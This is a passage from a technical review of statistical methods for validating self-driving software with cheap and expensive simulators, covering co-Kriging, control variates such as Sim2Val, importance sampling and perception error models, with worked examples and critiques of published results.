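*Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* applied the full formula, including the scale factor, to a real car. The researchers tuned six settings of a steering controller so that a Volkswagen Golf followed a planned path around an oval track. They gave each lap a score that combined position error, heading error and jerky steering, where lower was better. Settings tuned by hand scored 0.351, the best settings from simulation scored 0.282, and the settings found by the two-level method scored 0.258.

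The best of the 17 laps was the first, for which the algorithm chose its settings from simulated data alone, before it had any real results from which to learn a difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the learned difference helped. The study also reports no prediction error on held-out laps, so testers who want to use such a model for validation learn little about its accuracy.

In the SAE paper *Quantifying Accuracy and Robustness to Guide Fidelity Selection*, Emara, Balchanos and Mavris (2026) compare co-Kriging with two other ways of mixing fidelities. One switches between a simple and a detailed vehicle model during a run, and the other builds one vehicle from simple and detailed parts. The paper applies all three to a compact car, both cruising and making an evasive manoeuvre, and combines error and uncertainty into one score. Error is measured against the high-fidelity model,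 and uncertainty comes from inputs that aren't known exactly and from doubt about the form of the model itself. Some models with low errors had high uncertainty, so a tester who ranked them by error alone could pick an unreliable one.

Their abstract gives no error figures and does not mention held-out runs. The simulations are also open-loop, so the driver's inputs do not respond to what the car does. The study is therefore useful evidence about vehicle motion, but it does not test whether co-Kriging can predict the outcome of a scenario.

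Rex and colleagues made the clearest recent held-out comparison of one-level kriging with the Kennedy and O'Hagan model, using three problems unrelated to driving. The table gives a root-mean-square error that also includes the model's predicted variance. The units differ between rows.

| Problem | High-fidelity points | One-level error | Kennedy and O'Hagan error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical test function | 10 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
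| Flame speed, far outside the fitted temperatures | 16 | 0.168 | 0.036 |
| Air velocity in a supersonic flow | 45 | 0.131 | 0.026 |

The low-fidelity data cut the error by about four fifths in the two physical problems but increased it in the mathematical one, even though the model had 350 extra data points.

### What the formula assumes about the two simulators

The formula predicted the test function poorly because that function is the product of two low-fidelity functions, a wave and a decaying curve. The formula can only scale a low-fidelity result and add a difference term to it. If the true relation is a product, the difference term has to reproduce a complicated shape from ten points. Such products are common in driving. For example, late detection and a wet road may each be harmless alone but cause a crash together.

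Adding a low-fidelity simulator may not improve predictions if its results correlate poorly with those of the high-fidelity one. In *A survey on multi-fidelity surrogates for simulators with functional outputs* (2024), which covers simulators that produce whole fields or curves, models using one level did about as well as models using two when the levels were poorly correlated. *Multi-modal Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates with Conjugate Last-Layer Estimation* (2025) notes that co-Kriging may also bring no improvement when the relation between sources is nonlinear or discontinuous. More flexible versions replace the fixed scale factor with a learned curve. They did better than the original formula on the test function of Rex and colleagues but worse on the air flow. In the simulated part of the Volkswagen study, the original formula found good settings faster than the flexible one. A flexible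 model has more to estimate, which is harder with few high-fidelity runs.

*Bayesian learning of orthogonal embeddings for multi-fidelity Gaussian Processes* (2020) sets out a less obvious assumption of the formula, which is that once we have the low-fidelity result for a scenario, the low-fidelity results for other scenarios add nothing to what we know about its high-fidelity result. This assumption fails even when the two simulators differ only by a delay. Suppose the high-fidelity car reaches the crossing half a second later than the low-fidelity one. Its result for a pedestrian who steps off at 4 seconds then matches the low-fidelity result at 3.5 seconds, so the best predictor is the low-fidelity result for a neighbouring scenario. The two curves have the same shape, but their difference has a bump on one side of the dip and a hollow on the other.

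The method saves high-fidelity runs only if the difference between the two simulators' results is simpler than the high-fidelity result itself. In the worked example, the high-fidelity result drops sharply and recovers while the difference decreases gradually, so four high-fidelity runs are enough. If the difference were as irregular as the result, the tester would need as many high-fidelity runs as without the low-fidelity simulator, plus the low-fidelity runs. The Volkswagen researchers varied the difference directly by making the tyres in their low-fidelity simulation 1, 5 or 10 percent too strong. Learning slowed noticeably at 10 percent, but it was still faster than with no low-fidelity data.

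### How many parameters the method can handle

Every example so far has had six parameters or fewer. A Gaussian process predicts well only near scenarios the tester has run, and with many parameters, almost every scenario is far from all the others. *An Efficient Hierarchical Kriging Modeling Method for High-dimension Multi-fidelity Problems* (2023) notes that low-fidelity data reduce the computation needed to sample such a space but not the computation needed to build the model, which can itself become prohibitive.

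The computation needed to fit the model grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs multiplies it by eight. This affects the low-fidelity level most, since it has the most data. In the air-flow problem, one of the low-fidelity simulations supplied 58,179 points, too many for the researchers' hardware. They predicted the low-fidelity values from the nearest known points instead, and kept the Gaussian process for the 45 high-fidelity points.

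Real traffic takes far more than a dozen numbers to describe. Sinha and colleagues applied a two-level model to 44,911 recorded driving situations at Waymo, using one neural network to turn each situation into 512 numbers and a second to compress those to 12. The Gaussian process used only these 12 numbers. If two situations had similar values but differed in a detail that matters for safety, the model would predict nearly the same result for both, and additional runs could not help it distinguish them.

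### When failure begins abruptly

Both Gaussian processes assume that a small change in the scenario makes a small change in the result. Driving software often violates this assumption, because a small change can switch a planner from braking to swerving or cause a detector to miss a pedestrian.

In the pedestrian example, a parked van might hide anyone who steps off at around 5 seconds, but only in the high-fidelity simulator. The car then doesn't brake and the distance is zero. None of the four high-fidelity runs covers the times when the van hides the pedestrian. The low-fidelity simulator supplies the pedestrian's true position whether or not there is a van, and gives a distance of 2.0 metres at 5 seconds. The two-level model therefore predicts 0.8 × 2.0 − 0.1, or about 1.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.14 metres. The high-fidelity result of zero is more than ten standard deviations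 below this prediction. The standard deviation doesn't reflect the error because it relies on the same assumption of smoothness as the prediction.

Adding the crash to the model can make its other predictions worse. Suppose the tester now runs the high-fidelity simulator at 5 seconds, gets a distance of zero and adds the result to the model. The difference there is −1.6 metres, while the differences at the neighbouring points are +0.3 and −0.3. If a and the length scale stay the same, the smooth curve has to bend so sharply to pass through the new point that the predicted distance at 4 seconds drops from 0.4 metres to about −1.7, which is impossible. Fitting software would probably shorten the length scale. The new point would then distort fewer predictions, but each run would also give less information about nearby points, so the tester would need more runs.

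*Linking Gaussian Process regression with data-driven manifold embeddings for nonlinear data fusion* (2018) states that a smooth kernel with the same settings everywhere cannot in general capture data with jumps. In the Volkswagen tests, five of the 17 laps ended with the car too far off its path, and the researchers gave each of these laps a fixed cost of 1, about four times that of the best lap. The model then had to fit a smooth surface to data with a jump whose size the researchers had chosen.

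A jump is less of a problem if both simulators have it in the same place, because the subtraction removes much of it. A tester who knows where the jump is can also fit a separate model on each side. Using a graded safety measure can also help. Sinha and colleagues model time to collision and apply the pass/fail threshold afterwards, and they name the need for such a measure as a limitation of their method. This avoids the jump that the threshold creates, but not the one in the pedestrian example, which is in the distance itself.

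Adaptive sampling does not reliably find such a failure either. A method like that of Gong and colleagues uses its high-fidelity runs where it is uncertain whether the vehicle will pass or fail. At 5 seconds the two-level model predicts 1.5 metres, against a threshold of one metre, and puts the chance of a fail at about one in 3,000, so the algorithm would calculate almost no benefit from a high-fidelity run there. If it chose another low-fidelity run instead, the pedestrian would again be fully visible.

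## Using simulated results to sharpen estimates of real-world performance

A tester who needs only an average, such as a car's mean distance to the nearest vehicle, can use simulated results as a control variate, a measurement that is easy to collect and tends to rise and fall with one that is harder to collect. The tester doesn't have to predict how any single scenario will turn out, and so doesn't need to assume that results change smoothly from one scenario to the next. *Sim2Val*, from a team at NVIDIA, Harvard and Stanford, applies this classical statistical method to real driving.

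### How a control variate works

In a hypothetical example, a car completes 100 real drives, and its closest distance to another vehicle averages 10.0 metres. The tester reconstructs the same drives in a simulator, where the average is 12.0 metres, two metres too high. The tester then simulates 900 more drives in the same kind of traffic, which average 12.5 metres.

The two simulated averages differ by half a metre, which suggests that the 100 real drives happened to involve slightly closer traffic than usual. Adding that half metre to the real average gives an estimate of 10.5 metres. The simulator's two-metre error has no effect because it is in both simulated averages and cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other.

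With n paired drives and k further simulated ones, the general formula is

estimate = real average + β × (simulated average over the k further runs − simulated average over the n pairs)

The factor β, which is 1 in the example, converts simulated differences into real ones. If the simulator doubles every difference between scenarios, β should be about one half. For any fixed β, the term in brackets averages to zero over many repeats of the whole test, so the estimate is right on average however wrong the simulator is, although erratic simulator errors make it less precise.

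In practice the estimate is slightly biased, because testers usually calculate β from the same pairs they use for the estimate. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than the random error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *Sim2Val* suggests calculating β from separate data if the bias matters.

A much larger error can arise if the pairs and the further runs come from different kinds of traffic. Suppose the 900 further runs in the example took place in dense city traffic and averaged 9.0 metres. The same calculation would give 10.0 + (9.0 − 12.0) = 7.0 metres, although the car had not changed, and the tester could not detect the mistake from the formula. Both sets of scenarios have to come from the distribution the tester wants to know about. *Sim2Val* lists this requirement as a limitation, since developers tend to collect interesting or dangerous scenarios.

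### How much precision it adds

The variance of an estimate measures how much it would change if the tester repeated the whole test with new drives. For a plain average of n real drives it is Var(F)/n, where F is the result of one drive. If G is the simulated result, the variance of the corrected estimate is

(1/n) Var(F − βG) + (1/k) β² Var(G)

The first term comes from the pairs and the second from the further runs. Raising β from zero removes variation that F and G share, but it also brings in random variation from the further runs. The best compromise is β = (k/(k+n)) × Cov(F, G)/Var(G), where the covariance Cov(F, G) measures how strongly the two results vary together. (In the example, this would lower β from 1 to 0.9 and the estimate to 10.45 metres.) With this β, the variance becomes

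(1/n)(1 − (k/(k+n))ρ²) Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Rearranging the formula makes it easier to interpret:

Var(F) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + k)]

The simulator accounts for a share ρ² of the variation between drives. The estimate averages that share over all n + k scenarios and the rest over only the n real drives. With perfect correlation, its variance is Var(F)/(n + k), the same as for n + k real drives. A simulated run therefore never reduces the variance more than a real drive would, and the total reduction can't exceed the fraction k/(n + k).

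The table shows how many times as many real drives the tester would need to reach the same precision without the simulator.

| Correlation | Five further runs per pair | Unlimited further runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.1 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 5.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 6.0 | no limit |

At a correlation of 0.5, extra computing time is almost useless. Anything that lowers the correlation reduces the gain further, and random noise added to the simulated results can do this.

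*Sim2Val* also shows how to divide a fixed budget between real and simulated tests. Its solution amounts to running √(c) × ρ/√(1 − ρ²) simulations in total for each real drive, where c is the cost of a real drive divided by the cost of a simulated one. If a real drive costs 100 times as much, the best split is about 21 simulations per real drive at a correlation (ρ) of 0.9, but only about six at 0.5.

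### Results from real roads

The NVIDIA team tested the method on recordings of a car driving itself through intersections and along curved roads. Their simulator reconstructs each recorded scene and can produce new camera views when the simulated car leaves the original path. Each run replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the driving system take over for eight seconds. The team measured the distance to the nearest vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane. Real and simulated results correlated above 0.9 on both measures.

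The paper reports how much the variance fell compared with using the real drives alone. The last column can be calculated from those reductions, and the figure of 807 is given in the paper.

| Setting and measure | Pairs | Further simulated runs | Fall in variance | Real drives needed without simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections, nearest vehicle | 138 | 781 | 82.9% | 807 |
| Intersections, lane position | 138 | 781 | 81.7% | about 750 |
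| Curved roads, nearest vehicle | 75 | 423 | 69.5% | about 250 |
| Curved roads, lane position | 75 | 423 | 74.3% | about 290 |

(For the last row, the paper prints a variance of 0.0003, down from 0.0038. That would be a fall of 92 percent, more than the formula allows, so it is probably a misprint for 0.0010.)

In all four cases, k/(k+n) is about 0.85, so the variance could fall by at most about 85 percent. The intersection results are already close to that limit, so more simulated runs would improve them, but a more realistic simulator would barely help.

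The figure of 807 doesn't quite match the variance formula. The paper gives a correlation of 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections. With 138 pairs and 781 further runs, k/(k+n) is 781/919 = 0.850, and the formula gives

1 − 0.850 × 0.995² ≈ 0.159

Dividing 138 by 0.159 gives about 870 real drives. Rounding the correlation explains little of the gap, since any value that rounds to 0.995 gives between 865 and 875 drives.

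The discrepancy arises because the paper calculated its variances directly from the data, as its appendix describes. They are 1.0374 for the real drives alone and 0.1776 with the simulator. Multiplying 138 by their ratio gives just over 806, which rounds up to 807. The formula assumes that simulated results vary equally in the pairs and in the further runs, while the direct calculation uses the variation found in each set. The two answers would agree if the variance of the 781 further runs were about 10 percent higher than that of the simulated results in the pairs. A difference of that size could easily arise by chance in samples this small. By either calculation, the simulator improved the estimate as much as more than 650 additional real drives would have.

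The correction also lowered the estimated mean distance from 10.6 to 9.6 and its standard error from 1.02 to 0.42. The team had no larger set of real drives to compare with, so the experiment can't confirm that 9.6 is closer to the true mean.

### Learning a better control variate

The method also works between two simulators. The team used nuPlan, a driving data set with its own simulator. The target was the slower setting, in which other road users react to the car; in the faster setting, they follow fixed paths. The tests covered several kinds of scene and several measures, including how often time to collision fell below one second and the average distance between the car's path and a reference path (average displacement error).

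In the intersection scenes, the basic method reduced the variance by up to 22 percent, using 565 pairs and 1,320 additional low-fidelity runs. The correlation for the time-to-collision measure was only about 0.43. Four low-fidelity measures, combined to estimate an overall driving score, accounted for 57 percent of its variation at intersections and 52 percent near long vehicles.

To raise a low correlation, *Sim2Val* trains a small neural network to predict the hard-to-obtain result from the easily obtained measures and a description of the scene. The prediction then replaces G in the formula. In the intersection scenes, this reduced variance by as much as 35 percent, up from 22 percent.

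The pairs that train the network can't also be used in the estimate, because the network fits them unusually well and its errors would look smaller than they are. For scenes near long vehicles, the paper reports that the learned function raised the correlation for displacement error from 0.79 to 0.83. By its calculation, 303 pairs would then give the same precision as 715 high-fidelity runs alone, compared with 350 pairs for the basic method. The 303 pairs exclude those used for training. The appendix plots the same measure with 143 training pairs, which would bring the total to 446, more than the 350 the basic method needs.

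The paper's rule for deciding whether the learned function is worthwhile also leaves out the effect of having fewer pairs, since it compares only the two reductions in variance. With 715 pairs, 143 of them used for training, and 1,669 further runs, the rule predicts a gain, but the full formula gives the learned function a variance about 8 percent higher than the basic method's. The plot in the appendix also shows the basic method performing better until the number of further runs becomes much larger.

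A test with a four-legged robot shows how small the net gain can be. The correlation between simulation and reality was 0.07, and a learned function raised it to 0.62. *Sim2Val* states that the same precision would have taken 38 percent more real tests without simulation, but that figure again excludes the 50 pairs used for training. Counting those pairs, the variance fell by about 6 percent, equivalent to running about 6 percent more real tests.

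Training the network on other data leaves all the pairs available for the estimate. In nuPlan, a network trained only on other kinds of scene still reduced the variance. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, develops this idea further. Its method divides the expensive results into several groups, trains a network on all but one group, and uses the remaining group for the estimate. It repeats this for every group and averages the estimates, so every result contributes to both training and estimation. The method doesn't need paired runs, because the network can learn from older software versions, other regions or unrelated simulations.

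Luo and colleagues report two driving experiments. In the first, they estimated how accurately a system planned its path in Germany. Using earlier results from the United States and 86,848 German scenes in which nobody had tested the system reduced the variance of the estimate by 15 to 20 percent. In the second, they had 200 results for the newest version of a driving system and 1,000 for each of five older versions. The variance fell by 38.4 percent, and even a perfect predictor could not have reduced it by more than 56 percent because they had only 257 further scenes. Both experiments used recorded or simulated driving as the target, so they don't repeat the on-road test of *Sim2Val*. The scenes in the final estimate still have to come from the traffic in which the car will drive, though the older results can come from anywhere.

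### Whether the intervals contain the true value

Testers usually report an estimate with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true average in, say, 95 percent of repeated tests. A narrow interval is useful only if it contains the true average as often as it should.

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) examined this with a closely related method, prediction-powered inference. It takes the average of many simulated results and adds the average difference between paired real and simulated results. This is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1. They combined it with a way of building intervals that is valid for any number of tests, provided that results have a known minimum and maximum.

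In tests of robot arms that pick up and move objects, 60 objects were tested both physically and in simulation, and the two sets of results had a correlation of about 0.7. Adding 700 simulated objects reduced the width of the interval from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This took over 25 percent fewer real trials than reaching the same width with real tests alone. In another test, the correlation was close to zero and the simulator gave no benefit. The differences between real and simulated results varied twice as much as the real results, so correcting with them only added noise. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) has since used the same estimator in a benchmark for robots that handle objects.

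Badithela and colleagues also tested the intervals from *Sim2Val* on artificial data whose true average they knew. With 100 pairs and a high correlation, these intervals missed the true average too often as the number of simulated results grew. This happened in the cases where the *Sim2Val* intervals were narrower than those from prediction-powered inference. The researchers attribute the misses to choosing β from a small sample, which can make the remaining error look too small. The intersection test in *Sim2Val* also combined a very high correlation with few pairs, so its calculated precision may be somewhat overstated.

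*Sim2Val* can build its intervals with Chebyshev's inequality, which makes few assumptions about the data but gives an interval at 99.99 percent confidence that is 22 times as wide as one at 95 percent. The intervals of Badithela and colleagues widen much more slowly as the confidence level rises, which matters for safety claims.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes a newer approach that does not require paired simulated and real results or an accurate simulator. Its algorithm tests every possible value of the true average by placing imaginary bets against it. Simulators help set the size of each bet, but only real results determine whether it wins. The algorithm rules out a value once the bets against it have multiplied the starting money by 20. The chance of ever ruling out the correct value is at most 5 percent. A bad simulator therefore leads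 to poor bets and a wide interval of remaining values, but the interval is still valid. Chen and Weng report intervals about half as wide as those from other methods on average, and about a third narrower with 30 or fewer real trials. Their tests used artificial data and robots, not cars.

These intervals don't measure how well a simulator predicts a particular scenario. Lambertenghi and colleagues distinguish confidence in a measured average from the probability that simulation and reality lead to the same verdict. They point out that methods like *Sim2Val* provide no general confidence score for simulation results.

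### Why rare crashes need a different method

A car that keeps an average distance of 9.6 metres could still crash once in every thousand drives. Control variates are much less useful for estimating the crash rate itself, where each drive scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, every real score is zero, so the calculated β is also zero and the formula gives a crash rate of zero with zero variance.

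Even with some crashes in the data, the correlation is likely to be low. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 scenarios, the two simulators gave the same pass/fail result in 94 percent of scenarios, but both recorded a failure in only ten. The correlation between their results is 0.23, so the low-fidelity simulator could reduce the variance of the estimated failure rate by only 5 percent, however many runs it supplied.

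*Sim2Val* and *X4Val* estimate only averages and leave measures of rare, severe outcomes to future work. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang et al., 2022) does apply control variates to crash rates. It groups scenarios by how many of their variables are critical to safety, then estimates the difference between the unknown rate and a known quantity. But most methods for rare crashes begin by changing which scenarios the tester runs.

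### Using a cheap simulator to choose expensive tests

Importance sampling runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic, then gives each result a smaller weight to compensate. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) explain in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* that the simulator's main role here is to suggest which real tests to run. Engineers also combine low- and high-fidelity models in this way outside driving, for example in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2025).

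Dangerous scenarios are hard to find. Winkelmann, Vasconi and Müller (2022) reviewed earlier driving studies in *Transfer Importance Sampling*, and in most of them this search took more runs than the final estimate. They proposed searching in a low-fidelity simulator and using a high-fidelity one only for the final estimate.

Their method first runs a few hundred scenarios in the cheap simulator and fits a Gaussian process to the results. This model predicts a collision probability P for any scenario. The tester then draws scenarios at the frequencies found in real traffic and keeps each one with probability P. Only these scenarios go to the expensive simulator. The estimated collision rate is

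average P in traffic × average of (1/P for each collision, 0 for each safe run)

To see what the weights do, suppose pedestrians step out close to the car in 2 percent of encounters, where the model predicts a collision probability of 0.5. In the other 98 percent, it predicts 0.01. The average predicted probability is then 0.0198, and about half of the scenarios the tester keeps are close encounters. If the tester runs 100 of the kept scenarios and 20 end in a collision, all in close encounters, the estimated collision rate is 0.0198 × (20/0.5)/100, or about 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent without the weights.

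The estimate is unbiased as long as P is above zero wherever a collision is possible. However, a single collision in a scenario that the model predicts is safe raises the estimate greatly. In the example, one collision among the distant encounters would raise it from 0.8 to 2.8 percent.

Winkelmann and colleagues tested the method on a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. They varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and distance, the time of day, fog, wind and rain, using 8.5 years of weather data and pedestrian counts to set realistic frequencies. The expensive simulator was CARLA with the complete driving software Pylot. They compared two cheap alternatives:

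- a two-dimensional simulator with Pylot's planning and control software, plus a model of when and where its camera software detects the pedestrian
- a simpler concept model without Pylot, with a guessed formula for how fog, rain and time of day affect detection

All approaches converged on a collision rate of about 0.45 percent in CARLA. Used alone, the first low-fidelity simulator would have overestimated this rate by a factor of 5 and the second by a factor of 59. The table shows how much simulation each approach needed to leave at most a 1 percent chance that the true rate was more than 50 percent above the estimate.

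| Method | CARLA runs for the estimate | Total computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios in CARLA | 5,326 | $100.13 |
| Importance sampling, CARLA only | 1,318 | $28.54 |
| Guided by the 2D simulator with Pylot | 137 | $3.65 |
| Guided by the concept model | 1,765 | $33.59 |

The $3.65 cost, an apparent saving of 87 percent over importance sampling in CARLA alone, depends on stopping at the right moment. The risk estimate was too low until run 1,533, when it jumped because the car hit a pedestrian in a scenario that the low-fidelity simulator had rated as very safe. After 495 runs, even the upper end of its confidence interval was about 30 percent below the true rate. By run 1,533, the CARLA runs alone would have cost about $29, as much as importance sampling without the low-fidelity simulator.

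About 70 percent of the collisions in CARLA occurred between 7 and 9 in the evening, when low sun blinded the camera. Neither low-fidelity simulator reproduced this well. The concept model avoided the sudden jump because it predicted far too many collisions, which led to more tests of apparently safe scenarios. A tester can get similar protection by raising the smallest values of P, but this requires more runs. Winkelmann and colleagues deliberately left this out to see how the method behaved without it. Their high-fidelity tests were also simulated, so the experiment shows how to estimate the collision rate in CARLA, not on a road.

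The weights also depend on how common each scenario is in real traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) adjusts how often simulated human drivers make mistakes until the mix of crash types matches real statistics. It assumes that the crash rate from each kind of mistake is proportional to how often drivers make it. If the assumed frequencies are wrong, the estimated crash rate will be too, however many expensive tests the developer runs.

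## Adding realistic perception errors to a simple simulator

Low sun caused most of the collisions that Winkelmann and colleagues found in CARLA, but their low-fidelity simulators hardly showed the effect. Importance sampling corrected the final estimate without changing those simulators. Researchers can also change the low-fidelity simulator so that the planner receives objects with the kinds of error a real perception system makes.

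Many tests still use true positions. *Patronus* (2026), for example, describes a driving system whose planner reads exact positions, speeds and sizes from the simulator, so it receives the position of even a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper calls the resulting scores an upper bound on what the system could achieve with real sensors, and lists noise and occlusion as planned additions. The upper-bound assumption is usually fair, but may not always hold. With its default settings, the Tallinn shuttle collided more often when it had perfect positions than when it used lidar, although the two simulators also differed in other ways.

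### From true objects to perceived ones

A perception error model takes the simulator's list of objects and returns the list that a particular perception system would probably have produced. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

perceived world = true world + error

At every time step, the error model alters the list of objects before the planner receives it. It can delete an object, shift it, change its size or class, or add one that doesn't exist. This only works if the driving system passes such a list from perception to planning, so it can't be used with a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands.

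Researchers measure these errors by running the real perception system on recorded sensor data and comparing its output with the labelled true positions of objects. Piazzoni and colleagues used the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and nuScenes, a public set of 1,000 twenty-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. They divided the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep. For each cell and each of four visibility levels, they estimated how likely a detected object is to stay detected, how likely a missed object is to reappear, and how far a detected position tends to be from the true one. Where a cell had few examples, they also used data from neighbouring cells.

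The researchers built one model for a camera, one for lidar, and one for all sensors together, then ran each 500 times with a pedestrian stepping into the road. The car came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2 percent of runs with the camera model and in none with the other two. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner didn't foresee a collision. With true positions, the three sensor sets would have been indistinguishable. The study included no track tests to show whether a real camera-only car would perform this badly.

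The approach saves computation because the simulator doesn't have to render or process images. In *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022) estimate that those steps increase computation by about a factor of ten. They argue that realistic images may be unnecessary if the simulated perception system is accurate in the same situations as the real one. This condition is hard to meet, and most of the difficulties below come from it.

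### A margin of half a metre

Suppose that a car in a simple simulator always passes a parked van with 0.5 metres to spare. The simulator reports no collisions, however many times the tester runs it. Now suppose that the real perception system misjudges the van's sideways position by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The planner still aims to leave half a metre, but measures it from the wrong place. The car hits the van whenever the van seems more than 0.5 metres further away than it is, which is an error of more than one standard deviation in one direction:

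P(collision) = P(error > 0.5 m) = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Adding the error raises the failure rate from zero to 16 percent, and the rate depends heavily on the size of the error. A standard deviation of 0.25 metres would give 2.3 percent and one of 1 metre would give 31 percent, so a failure rate calculated from a guessed noise level is more or less a guess too.

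The calculation also assumes the error stays the same while the car passes. Suppose instead that the perception system produces ten position estimates, or frames, during the approach. The error in any one frame has the same distribution in every row of this table.

| How errors in the ten frames are related | What the planner does | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same error in every frame | Uses all frames or any one of them | 16% |
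| Correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next | Averages the ten frames | 12% |
| Independent | Averages the ten frames | 0.08% |
| Independent | Swerves too close after one bad frame | 82% |

Averaging ten independent errors reduces the standard deviation to 0.5/√10, or 0.16 metres, so the margin is more than three standard deviations. Averaging ten copies of the same error leaves it unchanged. If one bad frame is enough to cause a collision, independent errors are worse than repeated ones, because the car has ten chances to fail and the probability of a collision rises to 1 − 0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.82. A tester who measures the size of the errors perfectly but misjudges whether they are independent could therefore get the collision probability wrong by a factor of 200 in one direction or five in the other.

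*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) similarly splits perception error into measurement noise, bounded bias and random jumps, in order to analyse controllers mathematically. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) has the same aim and focuses on driving policies that allow for such errors.

### When an object disappears

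Persistence matters even more for missed objects. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99 percent of the time and processes 20 images a second. Suppose the car crashes only if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second. If errors are independent from one image to the next, the probability of missing it in all 20 images is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too low for anyone to ever see such a crash.

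But suppose that once the detector misses the obstacle, it has a 95 percent chance of missing it again in the next image. It can still be right 99 percent of the time overall, with its misses grouped into fewer but longer runs. The probability of missing the obstacle throughout a given second is then 0.01 × 0.95¹⁹, or about one in 265.

Innes and Ramamoorthy trained an error model for a camera-based detector, using 37,498 labelled objects from KITTI, a set of German traffic images. When tested on data left out of the fit (cross-validation), the model ranked a detected object above a missed one in about 78 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They then simulated a car braking behind another. Ten thousand ordinary runs produced no crashes, but importance sampling that favoured missed detections produced 52 crashes in 100 runs and an estimated crash probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

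I would not read that figure as a property of a real car.

The calculation multiplies the probabilities for separate images, so it assumes that perception errors in different images are independent once the model's inputs are accounted for. Those inputs include distance, vehicle type and occlusion, but not weather or light. If bright light dazzled the camera for one second, it would affect twenty consecutive images, and the calculation would wrongly treat their errors as independent.

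In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) made the car ahead vanish and reappear at random, controlling both how often Apollo could see it and how long each gap lasted. Collisions became rarer as the detection rate rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. The length of the gaps had a much larger effect, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate if the gaps were short.

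Short interruptions can be harmful, though. In another test, Apollo detected a crossing pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated the pedestrian as a new object. As the chance of this approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed and didn't brake. The pedestrian was only about to enter Apollo's path, unlike the car ahead in the earlier test, which was already in it.

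### ContextNoise

The most direct test of learned errors is *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study from Uber's self-driving group. The researchers imitated a system that detects road users and predicts their movements over the next three seconds. Their main data set held 6,500 recorded scenarios of 25 seconds each from North American cities, of which they set aside 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final test.

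Their best model, ContextNoise, is a neural network that receives a bird's-eye drawing of the scene showing the road map, the road users' true paths and the areas hidden from view. It learns to output what the real system reported for that scene, including objects that weren't there. The researchers compared it with true positions, with two kinds of random noise that ignore the scene, and with ActorNoise, which predicts errors for each road user separately.

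They gave the same planner real and simulated perception results, and recorded the scenarios in which its planned path led to a collision within three seconds. They measured collision agreement as the number of scenarios with a collision in both cases divided by the number with a collision in at least one. Unlike ordinary agreement, this measure ignores the many scenarios with no collision in either case. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

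| Errors added to true positions | Collision agreement | Real-perception collisions found | Spurious collisions per 100 real-perception ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 58.2% | 10 |
| Simple random noise | 34.5% | 92.7% | 169 |
| Random noise fitted to the data | 25.2% | 93.6% | 271 |
| ActorNoise | 57.6% | 63.6% | 10 |
| ContextNoise | 65.1% | 74.3% | 14 |

On the test set, the simple simulator found nearly all the collisions when given random noise, but only because it reported so many that most were spurious. With ContextNoise, it found 16 more of every 100 collisions than with true positions, but also raised about four more false alarms. It still missed a quarter of the collisions.

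For a simpler planner that only follows the car ahead, ContextNoise reached 61.3 percent agreement. (The paper's figures for that planner without noise, 52.9 percent agreement and 32.4 percent of collisions found, can't both be right, because agreement can never exceed the share found.)

Wong and colleagues also trained ContextNoise on smaller samples and measured the results on the validation set:

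| Training scenarios | Collision agreement | Collisions found | Difference in planned position after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (true positions) | 58.5% | 65.7% | 7.5 cm |
| 125 | 64.9% | 77.0% | 6.7 cm |
| 250 | 67.0% | 83.2% | 7.9 cm |
| 625 | 69.2% | 86.0% | 4.9 cm |
| 1,250 | 74.0% | 83.2% | 4.6 cm |
| 2,500 | 74.9% | 85.4% | 4.2 cm |

With 5 percent of the data, the model achieved about two fifths of the full gain in agreement. That is encouraging for a small developer, but for the car-following planner, training on 125 scenarios made the planned positions less accurate than using no noise, with a difference of 22.9 centimetres instead of 18.5.

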